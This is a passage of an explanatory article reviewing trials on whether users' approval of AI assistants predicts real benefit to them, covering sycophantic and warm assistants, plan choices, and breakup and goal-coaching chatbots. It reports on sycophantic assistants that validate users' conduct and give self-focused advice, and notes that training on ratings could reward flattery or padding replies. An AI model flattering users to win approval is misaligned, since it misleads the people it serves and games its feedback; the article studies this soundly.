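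The experiments probably overstate the effect of flattery, because they compared it with criticism. For the real quarrels, the researchers told one assistant to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and the other to treat it as morally unacceptable, according to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). If a balanced reply would have left people somewhere in between, part of the difference comes from the criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and report that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

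*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did compare flattery with neutrality, in an experiment with 1,099 people. Discussing a conflict once with a sycophantic assistant did not make them blame the other person more, or see the other side less well, than discussing it with a neutral assistant did. These outcomes aren't the same as willingness to apologise, but the result makes it more likely that criticism explains some of the earlier gap.

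It is also unclear whether flattery always changed people's intentions for the worse. In the live experiment, the researchers asked for ambiguous quarrels, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Because the researchers asked all their questions straight after the conversation, nobody knows who went on to apologise.

Ratings can also change without any change in the effect on users. In the second experiment with imagined quarrels, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. The replies were identical, but people rated them 0.64 points higher when they thought a person had written them. The label made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

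### Three weeks with a flattering assistant

One conversation might do little harm if friends and family later offer a more honest opinion, so Ibrahim's team also ran a longer trial. They randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. People with an assistant had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The researchers suggested topics such as ending a friendship and neglecting sleep because the user might be doing something unwise and easy agreement could do harm.

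All three assistants used GPT-4o. The model wasn't neutral even without an instruction to flatter, so the researchers added a second step that removed validating language from its replies.

Compared with the neutral and challenging groups, people who talked to the sycophantic assistant felt more understood after their conversations, were in a better mood and found the assistant more helpful. They were also more inclined to follow its advice. Their sense of being understood grew over the three weeks, even though the assistant had no memory of earlier conversations.

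The effects on users' lives away from the assistant were small. People with the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. With a difference of that size, a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

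This result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, although the researchers had planned it in advance. Three of the four main outcomes showed no significant difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility, and rating oneself above the average person. The fourth was whether people would rather take personal advice from the assistant or from friends and family. Both groups preferred friends and family, but the sycophantic group's preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale.

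Whether that shift is harmful depends on the advice. The sycophantic assistant's advice was more self-focused than the others' and showed less concern for other people, which is a reason to worry. But the three assistants did not differ in their effect on emotional well-being. The drop in social satisfaction was measured against the neutral assistant, so it doesn't show that people would have been better off with no assistant.

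A developer choosing between the sycophantic and neutral versions by ratings would pick the sycophantic one. The trial's best evidence suggests that users would gain nothing lasting from that choice and might end up slightly worse off.

### What the ratings were for

Ibrahim and colleagues also asked 500 people to try all three styles, without labels, and choose one to continue talking to. The sycophantic assistant was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than people who chose the other styles to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

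In another of the team's experiments, 391 people rated the support they received from either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. The sycophantic one scored much higher for recognising their strengths (by 0.73 standard deviations) and for understanding and care (0.54). The difference for practical advice and new perspectives was only 0.07 and not significant.

Asking users a narrower question, such as whether the reply contained useful information, might therefore reward flattery less than asking for a thumbs-up. Developers would need to test the wording, because "helpful" was evidently not narrow enough in the three-week trial. People may call a conversation helpful because it cheered them up. An assistant trained on the answers to a narrow question might also learn other ways to get favorable answers, such as adding more suggestions than users need.

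### A warm assistant over four weeks

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied "relationship-seeking" behaviour, such as joking, claiming to have feelings and showing a personal interest in the user. They controlled this behaviour with a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to a Llama model's internal activations. Adding more of the pattern made the model warmer, while subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. They made five versions, with strengths from −1 to +1, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of them for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

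People rated the warm versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the cold ones on scales from 0 to 100, averaged over the month. They did not rate the warm versions significantly more helpful. Appeal peaked at a warmth strength of +0.5 and was lower at +1. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 had a strength of about 0.28.

The warm versions' advantage in engagement shrank with use, from 11 points after the first conversation to 4 by the twentieth. People had grown a little tired of the warm versions and liked the cold ones more than they had at first. Kirk and colleagues conclude that ratings from single conversations, which developers typically use in training, exaggerate how much people will approve of warmth in the long run.

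Collecting ratings later would correct much of that exaggeration, but the warm versions were still rated higher after four weeks. To decide whether the warmth was good for people, a developer would need to measure something other than how engaging they found it.

The researchers tested this with standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and general well-being. Warmth raised ratings but made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small average effects over a month, in either direction.

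The trial also measured whether people wanted more of an assistant, separately from whether they liked it. Each week, people reported how sad they felt when their conversations ended. They were about 6 points sadder with the warm versions, and the difference grew slightly over the month even as the warm versions became less engaging. People who had used a warm version were also more interested in future AI companionship. A company that measured success by whether users wanted to return would have had reason to choose the warm versions throughout the month.

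This is weaker evidence of growing dependence than it may seem. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the assistant, and someone can miss a pleasant routine without depending on it. The researchers also classified 23% of participants as wanting the assistant more while liking it less. Each person answered the question about sadness only four times, so chance alone would put some people in that group. The comparison between versions is more informative. It implies about one extra person with this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one.

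The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British politics. People liked the emotional conversations more at first, but those who had them ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with people who had talked to the AI only once suggests that the politics group improved while the emotional group stayed about the same, but this is uncertain because people weren't randomly assigned to the comparison group.

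### Familiarity and memory

If ratings change as people get used to an assistant, a developer can't simply compare the ratings of long-standing users with those of newcomers. In a five-day trial at Google DeepMind, described in *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 992 people to an assistant that remembered their earlier conversations, one that had a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire, or one that knew nothing about them. Everyone talked to their assistant about relationships every day. Changes in how competent and useful people found the assistant, and how close they felt to it, had more to do with repeated use than with personalisation.

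Personalisation did affect what people shared with the assistant and how they felt about seeking advice. In the British trial, too, giving the assistant a memory led people to see it as slightly more of a friend and less of a tool, though it did not make the assistant more likeable or engaging. Average ratings would not have shown either change.

Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice about health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. According to the study's title, following the advice did not improve their well-being. Following advice is stronger evidence of trust than a thumbs-up, but it isn't evidence that the advice was good.

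### Choosing a plan before using it

Well-being is hard to measure and has many causes, but whether someone solved a problem can be checked exactly. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) used that outcome in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*. Language models wrote two step-by-step plans for each of 300 mathematics and trivia questions. Participants saw both plans and chose the one they thought would help them more. The researchers then gave them one of the two at random and recorded whether they got the right answer and how long they took. The 126 participants made 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts at following a plan.

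The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the mathematics questions and 56% of the trivia questions. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With roughly 150 questions of each kind, the margin of error is about 8 points, so these results don't show whether preferences predicted helpfulness any better than guessing.

The true agreement could be somewhat higher, because the researchers judged each plan's helpfulness from only about seven attempts. They adjusted for differences in skill between users, but with so few attempts they must sometimes have identified the wrong plan as the better one, which would push the agreement towards 50%. In their other comparison, which avoids this problem, people were about as fast and accurate with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen, so they weren't picking plans that suited them personally either.

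One question shows how a sensible preference can mislead. A basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, making four free throws and five two-point shots per game. How many three-point shots does she average per game? One plan finds her total points from three-point shots over all 15 games, then divides to get the average number of shots per game. The other starts with her average of 23 points a game, subtracts 4 for free throws and 10 for two-point shots, and divides the remaining 9 by 3. Most people preferred the first plan, perhaps because it was more familiar, but only 30% of those who used it got the answer right, compared with everyone who used the second.

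Both plans are correct, so a fact-checker would have passed both. The researchers examined 100 failed attempts at using the least helpful plans and found that most failed because people or AI agents made mistakes while carrying out valid steps. People tended to prefer shorter plans, but brevity did not predict which mathematics plans worked.

The six reward models that Balepur and colleagues tested had the same weakness. They agreed with users' preferences on 53% to 67% of questions, but picked the more helpful plan on only 51% to 60%. Training an AI on their scores would produce plans that looked better to users, with little assurance that the plans worked better.

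People stated these preferences before trying the plans. They might judge better afterwards, as the Air Force Academy's calculus students might have done. But users of an assistant often rate an answer as soon as they have read it, so the experiment is a reasonable test of immediate approval.

### When approval and benefit rise together

People who like an assistant often say that it helped them, but the same good mood may explain both answers. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), 76.5% of patients who used the standard version of an AI tool were satisfied, compared with 62.0% of the control group, and 77% felt prepared for their appointment, compared with 57%. Patients gave both answers right after using the tool, so the agreement between them is weak evidence that their appointments went better. Two other trials followed up with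 participants later.

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) tested a chatbot for people distressed by a breakup. The study randomly assigned 254 adults to either one chatbot conversation of about 20 minutes or a survey alone. On a scale of 0 to 10, the chatbot group's average willingness to recommend the app was 7.92, compared with 5.80 in the control group. A week later, scores on a questionnaire about breakup distress had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 in the control group.

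The chatbot's advantage had roughly halved after about a month, when distress had fallen by 9.8 points in the chatbot group and 7.3 in the control group. The control group improved about three-quarters as much without the chatbot, so a user who felt much better after a month might easily have given it too much credit. About a third of participants didn't answer the one-week survey, and everyone knew whether they had talked to a chatbot, which may have influenced their answers.

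The chatbot was designed to challenge users' beliefs, so its high rating shows that people don't always mark down an assistant for disagreeing with them. But it challenged beliefs such as "I'm not good enough", which most people would be glad to give up, whereas the critical assistant in the quarrel experiments told people they had behaved badly. Users may welcome useful disagreement if it makes them feel better about themselves but resent it if it makes them feel worse.

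Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, included a more demanding comparison. They asked employed adults to set three goals for the coming month. One group first talked to an AI career coach, another answered written questions on similar subjects, and a control group simply entered their goals. Straight afterwards, everyone said how likely they were to recommend the system. The researchers call this the NPS, but the figures they report are average answers from 0 to 10. Two weeks later, people rated their progress from 1 to 7:

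| Group | Willingness to recommend | Progress after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| AI coach | 6.83 | 3.45 |
| Written questions | 5.47 | 3.34 |
| No support | 4.73 | 3.02 |

The three groups ranked in the same order on ratings and on progress, but the ratings greatly overstated the value of the conversation. The step from written questions to the AI coach accounted for about 65% of the total gain over no support in willingness to recommend, but only about 26% of the gain in progress. The AI coach group made statistically significantly more progress than the group with no support, but not than the group with written questions. An employer choosing between the AI coach and a cheap questionnaire would learn little from the large gap in their ratings.

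Ratings look more predictive in the individual data. Across all 323 people in the analysis, willingness to recommend correlated at 0.30 with the progress they reported two weeks later, which is higher than any survey answer's correlation with retention in the Dutch study. Differences between the three groups explain only a small part of this, so people who liked their own session more tended to report more progress. But the same people gave both answers, and someone who is generally positive may rate both the system and their own progress highly.

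At the two-week follow-up, Schimpf and colleagues asked participants again whether they would recommend the system. The AI coach's lead over no support on this question had fallen from 0.86 to 0.32 standard deviations, almost the same as its 0.33 lead in goal progress. People may have revised their opinions once they saw how their goals were going, as some buyers did in the shopping experiment. Fading novelty could also explain the drop, as it seems to have done with the warm assistants.

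The progress figures have weaknesses too. People chose their own goals, and those who talked to the AI coach set more specific goals and more goals unrelated to work, so the groups weren't attempting the same things. The researchers also made the group answering written questions spend at least 20 minutes on them, and 53 people in that group gave up. If the people who disliked the questions most left, the remaining ratings are too high.

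In both trials, the AI scored about 2.1 points higher on willingness to recommend than a group that received no help. Yet the benefit at follow-up was 0.70 standard deviations in the breakup trial and 0.33 in the goal trial. The two outcomes are too different to compare strictly, but the example shows why a developer can't convert a gain in ratings into an expected gain for users.

Users' approval matched benefit most closely when researchers compared using an assistant designed to help against getting no help. It matched much less closely when they compared two assistants, two plans, or a chatbot with written questions. Developers who train on approval usually face this harder kind of comparison, because they are choosing between two responses from an assistant that people already use.

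### The trials side by side

The time lag in the table is the time between the rating and the outcome, or the length of the trial if people rated an assistant repeatedly.

| Study | Approval measure | Outcome | Time lag | Did they move together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Quality of replies; intention to use again | Willingness to repair a relationship | None | No, they moved in opposite directions |
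| Ibrahim and colleagues | Helpfulness; feeling understood | Satisfaction with social interactions | Three weeks | No, ratings rose and satisfaction fell slightly |
| Kirk and colleagues | How engaging and likeable the assistant was | Emotional and social health | Four weeks | No, ratings rose and health didn't change |
| Balepur and colleagues | Choice between two plans | Speed and accuracy in solving problems | Minutes | Barely, if at all |
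| Menzel and colleagues | Willingness to recommend | Distress after a breakup | One week and about one month | Yes, compared with no chatbot |
| Schimpf and colleagues, AI coach and no support | Willingness to recommend | Self-reported progress on goals | Two weeks | Yes |
| Schimpf and colleagues, AI coach and written questions | Willingness to recommend | Self-reported progress on goals | Two weeks | Unclear, ratings rose but progress hardly differed |
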